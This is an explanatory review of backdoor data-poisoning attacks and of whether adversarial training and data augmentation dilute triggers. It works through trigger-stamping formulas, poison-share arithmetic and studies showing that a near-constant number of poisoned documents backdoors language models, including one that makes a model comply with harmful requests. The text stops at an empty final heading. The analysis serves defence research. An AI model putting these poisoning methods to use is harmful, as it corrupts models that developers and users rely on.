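# Adversarial training and data augmentation as baseline defences against backdoor attacks, and trigger dilution in larger training sets

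## Backdoor attacks and the two default defences

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a chosen pattern, the trigger, to some of a machine-learning model's training examples so that the model learns to connect the pattern with an output of the attacker's choice. The trained model gives that output when an input contains the trigger and otherwise behaves normally. Backdoor attacks are one kind of data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated the first backdoor attacks on modern neural networks in *BadNets*. The danger has grown as it has become common to collect training data from the open web. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that nobody trustworthy supervises what goes into such data.

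Defenders tend to try adversarial training and data augmentation first, partly because both seem to give the model more data to learn from, which ought to make the trigger rarer.

### Planting and using a backdoor

The training set of CIFAR-10, a common benchmark in this research, has 50,000 small colour pictures in ten classes of 5,000 each, including deer, ships and trucks. Suppose an attacker who supplies part of the data picks 500 pictures that do not show trucks, puts the same 4-by-4-pixel patch in the corner of each, and labels them all "truck", leaving the size of the set unchanged. The patch is the trigger, "truck" is the target label, and the poison count, m, is 500.

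The defender, unaware of the attack, trains a classifier on the whole set. The content predicts the label in 49,500 pictures but not in the other 500, where a deer might be labelled "truck". According to Goldblum and colleagues, the classifier comes to rely on the patch because it is easy to learn and is the only thing that links those 500 pictures to their label. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, add that with the usual loss functions, examples the model gets wrong change its parameters more than examples it already gets right, so a few hundred mislabelled pictures can have a large effect.

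To use the backdoor, the attacker adds the patch to any new picture, and the model classifies it as a truck. Gu and colleagues trained a traffic-sign detector on pictures with triggers about the size of a Post-it note, then stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The detector labelled the sign a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

Ordinary testing does not catch this. In the same paper's experiments on handwritten digits, the backdoored networks' error on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points above that of an honestly trained network, and sometimes slightly below it. Clean accuracy, the percentage of trigger-free test inputs that the model classifies correctly, is therefore only half of what a defender has to measure. The other half is the attack success rate (ASR), the percentage of triggered test inputs that receive the target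 label. Turner and colleagues define it with a condition attached. If T is the operation that adds the trigger, f the trained model and y the true label of input x, then

ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = target label | y ≠ target label ]

The condition after the bar excludes pictures that already belong to the target class. Suppose the target class is "truck" and the test set has 10,000 pictures, 1,000 per class. The defender stamps the 9,000 pictures that do not show trucks, and if the model classifies 8,550 of them as "truck", the ASR is 95 per cent. If the real trucks had been counted, a model with no backdoor could have scored 10 per cent by recognising them. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) states its rate without this exclusion. This makes little difference with the 1,283 identities in its face-recognition data, but it would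 matter with ten classes.

### Two ways to apply a trigger

The patch in the example overwrites pixels. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, give the rule for such BadNets-style stamping. With b for the mask, it reads

x̃ = (1 − b) ⊙ x + b ⊙ t

Here x is the original picture, t is the trigger pattern, b is a grid of zeros and ones the size of the picture, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The trigger's pixels replace the picture's wherever b is 1, and the rest of the picture is unchanged. For a 4-by-4 patch on a 32-by-32 picture, b is 1 at 16 positions and 0 at the other 1,008.

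Chen and colleagues wanted something that a person would be less likely to notice, and blended a pattern faintly into the whole picture:

x̃ = (1 − α)x + αt

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the pattern shows. At α = 0.2, a pixel of brightness 100 under a trigger pixel of brightness 250 becomes 130. Their patterns included a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise. The attacker can use a low α in the training data, where somebody might inspect the images, and a higher one during the attack, since the ASR rose with α. In one variant, they blended sunglasses onto faces at α = 0.2 in only 57 training pictures, and got an ASR above 90 per cent when they added the glasses to the test faces at full strength.

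Cropping a picture can remove a patch from its corner, but it cannot remove a blended pattern that covers every pixel. Goldblum and colleagues note that in text the trigger can be a phrase, and one attack in their survey uses such a phrase to make a language model produce offensive completions.

### Dirty-label, clean-label and targeted attacks

The running example is a dirty-label attack, because anyone who opened the 500 files would see deer and ships labelled "truck". The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes this as the canonical strategy. It is effective, but the wrong labels can expose it. Turner and colleagues poisoned 100 of 50,000 training pictures, trained a separate classifier on 1,024 pictures known to be clean, and used it to rank the training set by how badly each label fitted its picture. The 300 worst fits included about 20 of the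 poisoned pictures, which were plainly mislabelled.

In a clean-label attack the poisoned pictures keep their correct labels. The attacker stamps the patch on 500 pictures that really do show trucks. The poison count is still 500 and the training set is the same size. Label agreement (the fraction of triggered training examples that carry the target label) is still 100 per cent, because every training picture with the patch is labelled "truck". Yet this simple version hardly works. When Turner and colleagues tried it, only one class exceeded 50 per cent attack success, even at 25 per cent poisoning. Wheels and a cab are enough to predict "truck", so the model can fit these pictures without learning the patch.

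They made the real features less useful to the model by altering each picture slightly before stamping the trigger on it. They either used a generative model to shift the picture towards another class or added a small perturbation that raised a classifier's loss. The picture still looked like a truck to a person, but it was harder for a model to classify, and the model learned the backdoor. Whether an attack succeeds can therefore depend on how hard the triggered examples are to classify without the trigger, which a defender does not learn from their number, their share of the data or their labels.

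Targeted poisoning uses no trigger pattern. The attacker picks one test picture, such as a photograph of a deer, and alters training pictures so that the model classifies it as a truck. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, distinguish backdoor from targeted attacks by what happens at test time. A backdoor works on many inputs, but the attacker has to modify each one. A targeted attack works without modifying the input, but only on inputs chosen in advance. Papers on defences often test against both, and protection against one is not evidence of protection against the other.

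### What the defender knows and controls

Gu and colleagues assumed that the victim outsources training to an attacker, who may change the data, the settings or even the finished weights. A defence that changes the training procedure is no use there, because the attacker runs the training. Adversarial training and augmentation are more relevant to a setting closer to that of Chen and colleagues, whose attacker can only add a few examples to the data and knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set. Even this much weaker attacker achieved an ASR above 90 per cent with about 50 poisoned pictures in a training set of around 600,000.

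The defender controls the training procedure: the loss, the optimiser, the number of passes over the data, and any transformation of the pictures before they reach the model. The defender does not know which 500 pictures the attacker altered, what the patch looks like, which label is the target, or whether there is an attack at all. Geiping and colleagues also assume no stock of vetted clean data, since after a breach of the data pipeline there may be no way to tell what is clean. They add that a backdoor, unlike an attack that lowers a model's general accuracy, causes no damage that the defender can see and adjust to, so the defender has to choose a defence without feedback.

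An attacker may know the defence and design the attack around it. This is called an adaptive attack, and the adaptation can take very little effort. Turner and colleagues observed that typical training pipelines already crop and flip pictures at random, which can obscure a patch in one corner. They copied the patch into all four corners, mirrored so that flips left the pattern unchanged, and every crop still showed it.

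### Adversarial training and data augmentation

Adversarial training began as an answer to a different problem. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly at test time so that an honestly trained model gets it wrong; no one has touched the training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed the defence as a problem with two nested parts:

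min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L for the loss (how badly the model does on an example), E for the average over examples, and δ for a change to the input. S is the set of allowed changes, for instance all those that move no pixel by more than a small amount ε. The inner part finds the allowed change that gives the highest loss on a given picture, and the outer part adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on that altered picture. In practice, the training loop takes a batch, alters each picture in several small steps that raise the loss while staying inside S (a method called projected gradient descent), and updates the model on the altered pictures with their original labels.

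Gao and colleagues report the argument that adversarial training should help against backdoors because a model that keeps its prediction when somebody perturbs a picture should also keep it when somebody adds a patch. But the 500 stamped pictures are labelled "truck", so adversarial training also trains the model to keep answering "truck" when those pictures change. Theory alone does not settle which effect is stronger. Gao and colleagues cite earlier studies that found adversarial training gave poor protection or even strengthened the backdoor.

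Data augmentation means training on transformed or mixed versions of existing examples. The simplest kinds are random crops and horizontal flips. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested stronger kinds as defences. Cutout erases a random part of each picture. Mixup blends two pictures and their labels in the same proportions. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and splits the label in proportion to area. For example, if a deer picture with a trigger patch is labelled "truck" and part of a ship picture covers 70 per cent of it, the new label is 70 per cent "ship" and 30 per cent "truck", whether or not the patch is still visible. These methods can therefore interfere with both the trigger and its label.

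Neither adversarial training nor data augmentation became prominent as a backdoor defence, and convenience explains much of why they are defaults. Geiping and colleagues sort defences into filters that find and remove bad data, repairs to a model after training, and training routines that tolerate bad data. Adversarial training and augmentation belong to the third group. They don't need the working detector that filters require, or the small set of clean examples that most repair methods require, according to Gao and colleagues. They also need little new code. Borgnia and colleagues describe augmentation as a small change to a standard pipeline, and Datta, Martinovic and colleagues (2021), in *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In*, adopted versions of both approaches because a defender can implement them easily. Many teams already use augmentation to improve accuracy on new data, or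 adversarial training to resist adversarial examples. However, adversarial training is slow because it needs extra passes through the network to compute the altered pictures.

### The dilution argument

Datta and colleagues, who study several attackers poisoning the same data, give a further reason for choosing adversarial training as the baseline defence. They say it increases the total size of the dataset at each training step, which "would naturally dilute the frequency of a trigger from an attacker". They include data augmentation as a second baseline to account for this dilution and for changes in the features that the model learns from.

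If the defender adds enough pictures without the patch, the attacker's 500 patched pictures become a smaller share of the training data, which should weaken the link between patch and label. Datta and colleagues give this as a reason for choosing their baselines but do not test it. They neither count triggers before and after either defence nor enlarge the training set while keeping everything else fixed.

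How much a larger training set dilutes the trigger depends on what the extra pictures are. Mądry and colleagues describe replacing each training picture with its altered counterpart, so a set of 50,000 pictures stays at 50,000. Even if a defender keeps the originals and adds the altered versions, an altered copy of a stamped picture will usually still have its patch and its label "truck". A rarer trigger also does not necessarily mean a weaker backdoor. The face-recognition attack of Chen and colleagues succeeded with roughly one poisoned picture in 12,000, compared with one in 100 in the running example.

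## Working out a trigger's share of the training data

A defender can check the dilution argument by counting, before training any model. In the running example, the attacker altered m = 500 of n = 50,000 pictures, so the poison share, m/n, is 1 per cent. *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy* (2026) defines the poisoning rate the same way and also assumes that the attacker alters existing pictures, which keeps the size of the set fixed. If the attacker had added 500 pictures instead, the set would have grown to 50,500 and the share would have been 0.99 per cent.

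The defender does not know m and so cannot calculate the real share, but can still calculate the factor by which a planned change would multiply it. For most changes, this factor does not depend on m.

### What a "poison rate" is a fraction of

Papers use "poison rate" for several different fractions. In the dirty-label version of the example, 5,000 real trucks and 500 patched pictures of other things carry the label "truck", so the patched pictures make up 500/5,500, or 9.1 per cent, of the target class. In the clean-label version, the patched pictures are themselves trucks, so the figure is 500/5,000, or 10 per cent. Borgnia and colleagues describe one of their backdoor experiments as patching 10 per cent of the target class, which on CIFAR-10 is 500 pictures, or 1 per cent of the training set. Turner and colleagues found that faint versions of their trigger still worked when they poisoned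 6 per cent or more of the dog class, which is at least 300 pictures, or 0.6 per cent of the training set. In a dataset with 1,000 classes of equal size, 10 per cent of one class would be 0.01 per cent of the whole.

Datta and colleagues use "poison rate" for the fraction of one attacker's own contribution that is poisoned. In their experiments the defender supplies 40 per cent of the data pool and the attackers supply the rest, so a lone attacker with a poison rate of 0.2 poisons 0.6 × 0.2 = 12 per cent of the pool. The poison rate also sets how much of the picture the trigger can cover and how densely it fills that area. When they raise the rate from 0.2 to 0.9, they therefore change both the trigger and the number of triggered pictures, and the result cannot be attributed to either change alone. *Backdoors Stuck At The Frontdoor* (Datta and Shadbolt, 2022) separates the attacker's local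 rate from the "real poison rate", which is one attacker's poisoned examples divided by the size of the joint dataset and which shrinks as more attackers split the pool.

Label agreement is easy to confuse with the share of the target class because both have the 500 poisoned pictures as the numerator. Label agreement, still 100 per cent here, divides them by all pictures with the patch, while the class share divides them by all pictures labelled "truck". Since the model predicts a label from a picture, label agreement measures how reliably the patch indicates the label.

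### Adding clean pictures

If the defender adds k clean pictures, the poison share becomes m/(n + k). With k = 50,000, it falls to 0.5 per cent. Reducing it to 0.1 per cent takes 450,000 clean pictures, nine times the original set. In general, dividing the original share by r takes (r − 1)n clean pictures. The poison count stays at 500 and label agreement at 100 per cent.

The effect on the class share depends on the labels of the new pictures. If 5,000 of the 50,000 are trucks, the class share falls to 500/10,500, or 4.8 per cent, and if none are, it stays at 9.1 per cent. A defender who adds only 5,000 truck pictures reaches the same 4.8 per cent with a tenth of the new data, but the trigger's share of the whole set then falls only to 0.91 per cent.

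All this assumes that the new pictures come from somewhere the attacker cannot reach. If the defender doubles the set by scraping the same websites again, and the attacker has poisoned 1 per cent of those pictures too, the result is 1,000 poisons in 100,000 pictures and no dilution at all. Suppose that j of the k added pictures have both the trigger and the target label. Then

new poison share = (m + j)/(n + k)

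and this is smaller than m/n exactly when j/k is smaller than m/n. In other words, additions dilute the trigger only if they contain the attacker's trigger-label pairing less often than the set already does. They dilute it most when j is zero.

### Copying and transforming pictures

Suppose the defender stores a slightly brightened copy of every picture. Then k = n and j = m, because the 500 poisoned pictures are copied too, and their copies keep the patch and the label "truck". The set now has 1,000 poisons in 100,000 pictures. The share is still 1 per cent, but each pass through the data includes twice as many triggered pictures.

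Copying only trusted pictures does dilute the trigger. If the defender in Datta and colleagues' arrangement supplied 20,000 of the 50,000 pictures and adds one altered copy of each, the trigger's share falls to 500/70,000, or 0.71 per cent. Four copies of each bring it to 0.38 per cent. Drawing the trusted pictures more often during training has the same effect on the share without storing extra copies. A copy lowers the share as much as a new photograph would, but it gives the model much less new information. The method requires trusted pictures, which Geiping and colleagues assume the defender does not have.

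If a transformation destroys the trigger with probability d, then on average (1 − d)m pictures still work as poisons. The value of d depends on the trigger as well as the transformation. For example, a common recipe for CIFAR-10 adds a border of 4 blank pixels on each side of the 32-by-32 picture and then cuts out a random 32-by-32 window. The window has nine possible positions in each direction, and a 4-by-4 patch in one corner stays whole in five of them, so it survives with probability 5/9 × 5/9, or about 31 per cent. That makes d about 0.69 and leaves an average of 154 poisoned pictures with a whole patch, or 0.31 per cent of the set.

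At least one patch of Turner and colleagues' four-corner trigger stays whole in every window, so d is zero. They found that ordinary augmentation made the one-corner trigger essentially ineffective but raised the ASR of the four-corner trigger. The calculation fits the gap between the two triggers but does not explain the rise, since the number of working poisons is the same with and without the crops.

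The 346 pictures that lose their patch stay in the training set. They are now ordinary label errors, deer and ships labelled "truck" with no shared trigger. Label agreement is still 100 per cent, because only pictures with a whole patch count as triggered.

Mixup nearly doubles the number of training pictures that contain the patch, though it makes the patch fainter. If the training loop blends each picture with another chosen at random, the chance that at least one of the pair is poisoned is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99 per cent. Borgnia and colleagues draw the mixing proportion evenly between 0 and 1, so a poisoned picture contributes half of the blended label on average. Since 11 per cent of its partners also have the label "truck", about 55 per cent of the label on a triggered blend is "truck" on average. This fall in label agreement helps the defender less than it appears to, because the blends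 with the strongest patch also have the most "truck" in their labels.

### Epochs and presentations

The brightened copies above were saved to disk. Most pipelines instead use online augmentation, which leaves the 50,000 files unchanged and transforms each picture afresh every time the training loop loads it. To compare the two methods, a defender has to count epochs (full passes through the data) and presentations (times the model trains on a picture).

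Datta and colleagues train for 50 epochs with batches of 32. On the running example, those settings give 2.5 million presentations, 25,000 of them triggered, and 78,125 parameter updates. A defender who stores ten versions of every picture and trains for five epochs gets the same three totals, although the stored set is ten times as large.

The two methods differ when the transformation can destroy the trigger. If the defender crops every picture once and stores the result, about 154 of the 500 poisoned pictures keep a whole patch in every epoch and the other 346 never have one. With online augmentation, which makes fresh crops each epoch, an average of 154 still keep a whole patch, but the set of pictures changes. After five epochs, about 84 per cent of the 500 have appeared with a whole patch at least once, and after 50 epochs practically all of them have. Both methods show the model a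 whole patch about 7,700 times in 50 epochs, but online augmentation spreads these over more pictures.

Adding clean data also increases the number of updates unless the defender trains for fewer epochs. Suppose the set doubles to 100,000. If training still lasts 50 epochs, it includes 25,000 presentations of triggered examples, as before, but twice as many updates. If the defender halves the number of epochs to keep the updates at 78,125, the presentations of triggered examples fall to 12,500. The poison share is 0.5 per cent either way. A drop in ASR in the shorter run might therefore come from the lower share or from fewer presentations of triggered examples.

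Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean data could strengthen a backdoor. They fine-tuned a language model for ten epochs on 5,000 poisoned examples, with a user's name as the trigger, and then on mixtures with up to 100,000 clean examples added. Training on the largest mixture involved 21 times as many examples, counting repeats, as training on the poisoned examples alone, so the extra training might have strengthened the backdoor. As a control, they trained on the poisoned examples alone for as many steps as the largest mixture took, or about 210 epochs if the batch size was the same. The backdoor still did not appear. They did not repeat this control for the smaller mixtures.

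Batch size can matter too. Clarke and colleagues report that, at very low poison shares, more clean data weakened the backdoor again once a batch contained fewer than one poisoned example on average. At a share of 1 per cent, a batch of 32 contains an average of 0.32 poisoned examples, and about 72 per cent of batches contain none. At 0.5 per cent, the proportion of batches with none rises to about 85 per cent. One per batch may not be a meaningful threshold for other attacks, but a defender comparing two training runs should at least keep the batch size the same.

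### Triggered pictures with correct labels

A defender who knows or can guess the trigger can also put the same patch on correctly labelled pictures. Suppose the defender adds 1,500 patched pictures of deer, ships and other things that are not trucks. Only the attacker's 500 of the 2,000 patched pictures are now labelled "truck", so label agreement falls to 25 per cent. With r such additions it is m/(m + r). The attacker's share of the set falls only from 1 to 0.97 per cent, while the patch becomes almost four times as common, appearing in 3.9 per cent of the set. The patch is now a much poorer clue to the label, although by the dilution argument its greater frequency should leave the defender worse off.

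If the defender picks the 1,500 at random from all ten classes, about 150 will be real trucks, whose correct label is the target label. Agreement is then 650/2,000, or 32.5 per cent. Adding more images picked this way brings agreement closer to 10 per cent but never below it.

*Self-Purification Mitigates Backdoors in Multimodal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a result that fits this reasoning. The defence generates purified versions of the training examples, including the triggered ones, and fine-tunes the model on them. When the attack poisoned between 10 and 50 per cent of the data, the ASR after the defence stayed below 3 per cent. The paper suggests that a higher poison share also produces more examples that contain the trigger but show neutral behaviour, and that these suppress the backdoor.

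All of this applies only if the defender's patch resembles the attacker's. In the defence that Datta and colleagues call agent augmentation, the defender stamps its own random patterns on pictures it has supplied and keeps their true labels. Because the attacker's pattern is different and the defender's pictures were already in the set, the attacker's poison count, poison share and label agreement all stay the same. Any protection has to come from the model generalising from the defender's patterns to the attacker's.

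### Does adversarial training enlarge the dataset?

In their dilution argument, Datta and colleagues assume that augmentation enlarges the training set. Whether it does depends on how the training loop handles the original pictures, which has varied from the beginning.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) describes mixing a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples into the original training set, which makes the set larger. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave equal weight to the loss on each picture and the loss on its altered version, so every picture counts twice. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) also trains on both versions, and reports better performance than with altered pictures alone. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, replaced 16 of the 32 pictures in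 each batch with altered versions and kept the batch at 32, which they noted differed from earlier practice. Mądry and colleagues replaced every picture. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) reports experiments that keep all the altered pictures in a batch and remove between 20 and 100 per cent of the clean originals.

In the running example, a batch of 32 contains 0.32 poisoned pictures on average. If the loop adds an altered version of every picture, these figures double to 64 and 0.64. If it replaces half or all of the pictures with altered versions, they stay the same. The poisoned share is 1 per cent in every case, provided that the patch survives and the loop treats poisoned and clean pictures alike. The extra passes through the network that compute the alterations do not count as presentations, because they do not change the model's parameters.

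Goodfellow and colleagues compare adversarial training to a labeller that "copies labels from nearby points", so the altered copy of a poisoned picture keeps the attacker's label. A bold patch usually survives too. Kurakin and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16 brightness levels out of 255, so a white patch pixel at 255 can fall no lower than 239. A faint trigger is more vulnerable. One of the triggers that Turner and colleagues tested differed from its background by 16 levels, and a change of that size could in principle cancel it.

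Let d now be the probability that the adversarial alteration destroys the trigger. The share of working poisons is then

(1 − d)m/n if altered pictures replace the originals

(1 − d/2)m/n if the loop adds an altered version of every picture

With d = 0, both formulas give the original 1 per cent. With d = 1, replacement leaves no working poisons, while adding leaves the 500 originals in a set of 100,000, or 0.5 per cent. The share therefore falls only if the alteration damages the trigger, and the version of adversarial training that enlarges the set keeps the attacker's original examples. The dilution argument would lead a defender to expect nearly the opposite.

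The 2021 argument therefore holds when the defender adds altered copies only of pictures known to be clean. It partly holds when the loop adds altered copies of every picture and the alteration erases the trigger from some of them. It fails for the replacement method of Mądry and colleagues, which does not enlarge the training set. It also fails when the loop copies every picture and the trigger survives, because the poisoned pictures multiply along with the rest. These conclusions are derived from the definitions and are not reported findings. Datta and colleagues give results for CutMix, agent augmentation and a defence that trains a separate model for each contributor, but not for ordinary adversarial training.

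The table shows the result of applying each intervention to the running example, with counts for one epoch. The added and trusted pictures are assumed to be spread evenly over the ten classes unless noted otherwise.

| Intervention | Size of set | Pictures with a working patch | Of these, labelled "truck" | Poison share | Share of "truck" class | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 | 500 | 500 | 1.00% | 9.1% | 100% |
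| Add 50,000 clean pictures | 100,000 | 500 | 500 | 0.50% | 4.8% | 100% |
| Add 50,000 pictures from the same poisoned source | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00% | 9.1% | 100% |
| Store a copy of every picture, patch intact | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00% | 9.1% | 100% |
| Random crops, one-corner patch (d ≈ 0.69) | 50,000 | about 154 | about 154 | 0.31% | 2.8% | 100% |
| Add one altered copy of each of 20,000 trusted pictures | 70,000 | 500 | 500 | 0.71% | 6.7% | 100% |
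| Add 1,500 patched non-trucks with correct labels | 51,500 | 2,000 | 500 | 0.97% | 9.1% | 25% |
| Adversarial training, replacing originals, patch survives | 50,000 | 500 | 500 | 1.00% | 9.1% | 100% |
| Adversarial training, adding altered copies of everything, patch survives | 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00% | 9.1% | 100% |
| Adversarial training, adding altered copies of everything, trigger erased from the copies | 100,000 | 500 | 500 | 0.50% | 4.5% | 100% |

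## Whether a smaller share weakens the backdoor

In the running example, adding 50,000 clean pictures halves the poison share to 0.5 per cent and leaves the poison count at 500. This weakens the backdoor if the share hypothesis is right, because the ASR then depends on m/n and the attacker would need 1,000 poisoned pictures in the doubled set to reach the same ASR as before. If the count hypothesis is right, the ASR depends on m, and 500 poisoned pictures are enough however many clean ones the defender adds.

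Most experiments vary the poisoned fraction of a fixed-size training set, so the number of poisoned examples and their share rise together, and their effects can't be separated. Testing the effect of share requires keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed while changing the amount of clean data.

### A near-constant count in pretraining

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on language models in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, the ratio that an earlier scaling study had found makes the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For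 each of these eight combinations of model and data size, they mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data at random positions, and they trained each of the 24 resulting configurations with three random seeds, which made 72 models.

The backdoor made the model produce gibberish. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. The team had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, token by token, and is very high for gibberish. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

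With 250 documents, the attack worked at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200 by the end of training. Those documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 per cent of the 600-million-parameter model's standard training set and 0.00016 per cent of the 13-billion-parameter model's. The share fell more than twentyfold without weakening the attack. Charts in Anthropic's account of the study show a final rise of about 240 in the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 in the others. If a smaller share weakened the backdoor, the smallest model would have shown the strongest effect, because its share was highest. With 500 documents, the results for the four sizes were hard to tell apart.

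With 100 poisoned documents, the attack failed on every model. The same account plots perplexity against the number of poisoned documents a model has seen, which shows where the threshold lies but not why. The two largest models behaved normally until they had seen about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, the 2-billion-parameter model until about 100 to 200, and the smallest until about 150 to 250. A run with only 100 therefore ends before the backdoor appears.

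Larger models learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the dilution in their larger training sets. The runs at half and double data avoid this confound because the model stays the same size. In these runs, perplexity began to climb after about the same number of poisoned documents, regardless of the size of the training set. This is the most direct pretraining evidence for the count hypothesis, although the amount of clean data varies only fourfold.

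### Spacing the poison out

Souly and colleagues then varied how the poison was spread through training. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its pretraining with a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. Over 300 training steps they varied the poison share from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Runs with a low share took longer to reach a given ASR, but they needed about the same number of poisoned examples, even though they included many more clean ones.

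They also varied how often a batch contained poison (every batch, every second or every fifth) and how much of each poisoned batch was poison (10, 25 or 50 per cent). The spacing between poisoned batches made almost no difference, but when more of a batch was poisoned, the model needed more poisoned examples in total. The team suspects this is because the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and a dense batch uses up many examples in one update. In a realistic attack, poison would rarely be that dense.

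In a further test, they poisoned copies of Pythia that had already trained on 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 clean batches. With the same learning rate for all three, the attack success rate was high after four fully poisoned batches in each case, so up to four times as much earlier clean data gave no protection.

### The same test in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a pretrained model to a task, allows a much wider range of dataset sizes. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that it would comply with harmful requests when they contained a trigger. The number of poisoned examples largely determined the ASR, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They fitted an equation to these results:

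ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^m)

By this equation, an ASR of 50 per cent requires about 17 poisoned examples in a set of 1,000 and about 20 in a set of 100,000. The poisoned share falls from 1.7 to 0.02 per cent, while the required count rises by three or four. The team warns that other equations would fit the same points, so the formula should not be applied far beyond the range they tested.

Results were similar for a language-switching backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo. It reached an ASR above 80 per cent with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples in training sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The learning rate mattered far more than the amount of clean data. In the sets of 1,000, raising the learning rate sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

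In *SilentCall*, a separate group (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) later reproduced the pattern for a backdoor in a tool-using agent. Across 161 fine-tuning runs, the number of poisoned examples determined whether the backdoor took hold. It never did with fewer than 750, even when poisoned examples made up nearly half the data. The required number can evidently differ a good deal between attacks, but for a given attack it stays nearly constant as clean data grows.

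### Why the size of the set can cancel out

A simplified model of training shows how this could happen. It follows a single weight, w, that affects the output only when the trigger is present. It assumes that every poisoned example contributes the same upward push, g, to w, that clean examples contribute nothing, and that the learning rate, η, is constant. The optimiser is plain gradient descent, which averages the pushes in a batch and multiplies the result by η.

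A batch of B examples contains mB/n poisoned ones on average, so

average push per step = η · (1/B) · (mB/n) · g = ηg · m/n

One pass over the data takes n/B steps, and therefore

total push = (n/B) · ηg · m/n = ηg · m/B

The size of the training set, n, cancels out because extra clean examples weaken the average push at each step but also add steps. If the backdoor appears once w passes a certain level, the attacker needs the same minimum number of poisoned examples whatever the size of the training set.

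The cancellation fails if the defender fixes the number of steps, T, in advance. The total is then ηgT · m/n, which depends on the share. It also fails when weight decay has had time to act. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction, ηλ, at each step, and w stops growing once the shrinkage equals the average push:

ηλw = ηg · m/n, so w = (g/λ) · m/n

The table applies the three cases to the running example, with batches of 32.

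| Training | Formula for w | 50,000 pictures | With 50,000 clean pictures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, no weight decay | ηg · m/B | 15.6 ηg | 15.6 ηg |
| Fixed at 1,563 steps, no weight decay | ηgT · m/n | 15.6 ηg | 7.8 ηg |
| Long training with weight decay | (g/λ) · m/n | 0.010 g/λ | 0.005 g/λ |

Pretraining usually makes a single pass over its data, which resembles the first row. An image classifier that trains for many epochs may be closer to the last row. The weight approaches its final level over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, that is 20,000 steps, far fewer than the 78,125 in the 50-epoch run described earlier. A result from language-model pretraining therefore may not carry over to a small image classifier.

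The model is crude, and some of its predictions are wrong. It implies that a sixteenfold higher learning rate cuts the number of poisoned examples required sixteenfold, but in GPT-3.5-turbo the number fell by a factor of 4.5. It also implies that the density of poisoned examples in a batch makes no difference. Optimisers such as Adam could explain part of the mismatch, because they rescale each update and so limit how far one heavily poisoned batch can move the weights. In real training, each poisoned example also moves the weights less as the network learns the backdoor.

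### When clean examples strengthen the backdoor

Adding clean examples can strengthen the trigger's effect, contrary to the assumption that they leave its weight unchanged. In the fine-tuning experiment by Clarke and colleagues described earlier, the backdoor was meant to make the model answer in German. The rate of German answers to triggered prompts rose from zero without clean data to 72 per cent in the largest mixture. In training sets fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate peaked at 58.7 per cent when 30 per cent of the data was poisoned and fell to zero when all of it was.

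They got a similar result with handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, labelled them all "7", and trained a classifier on these and correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. When they tested it on pictures of those four digits with the patch added, it labelled 9.8 per cent of them "7". After they added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of 0 to 4 without the patch to the training set, the figure rose to 60.5 per cent.

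Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. In the smaller digit set, every picture of a 0 to 4 has the patch and the label "7", so the classifier can fit the labels from the digit's shape alone. When clean pictures of the same digits with other labels are added, only the patch can account for the "7", so the classifier learns to link the patch to that label.

The running example already contains this contrast, because most deer and ship images in the set have no patch and are labelled correctly. Adding more of these clean images would probably help little. The danger is greater in small fine-tuning sets where nearly every example of some task comes from the attacker. Unrelated clean data did not have the effect, and the attacker needed a minimum number of poisoned examples even when there was plenty of matched clean data.

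### Experiments that vary the poison rate

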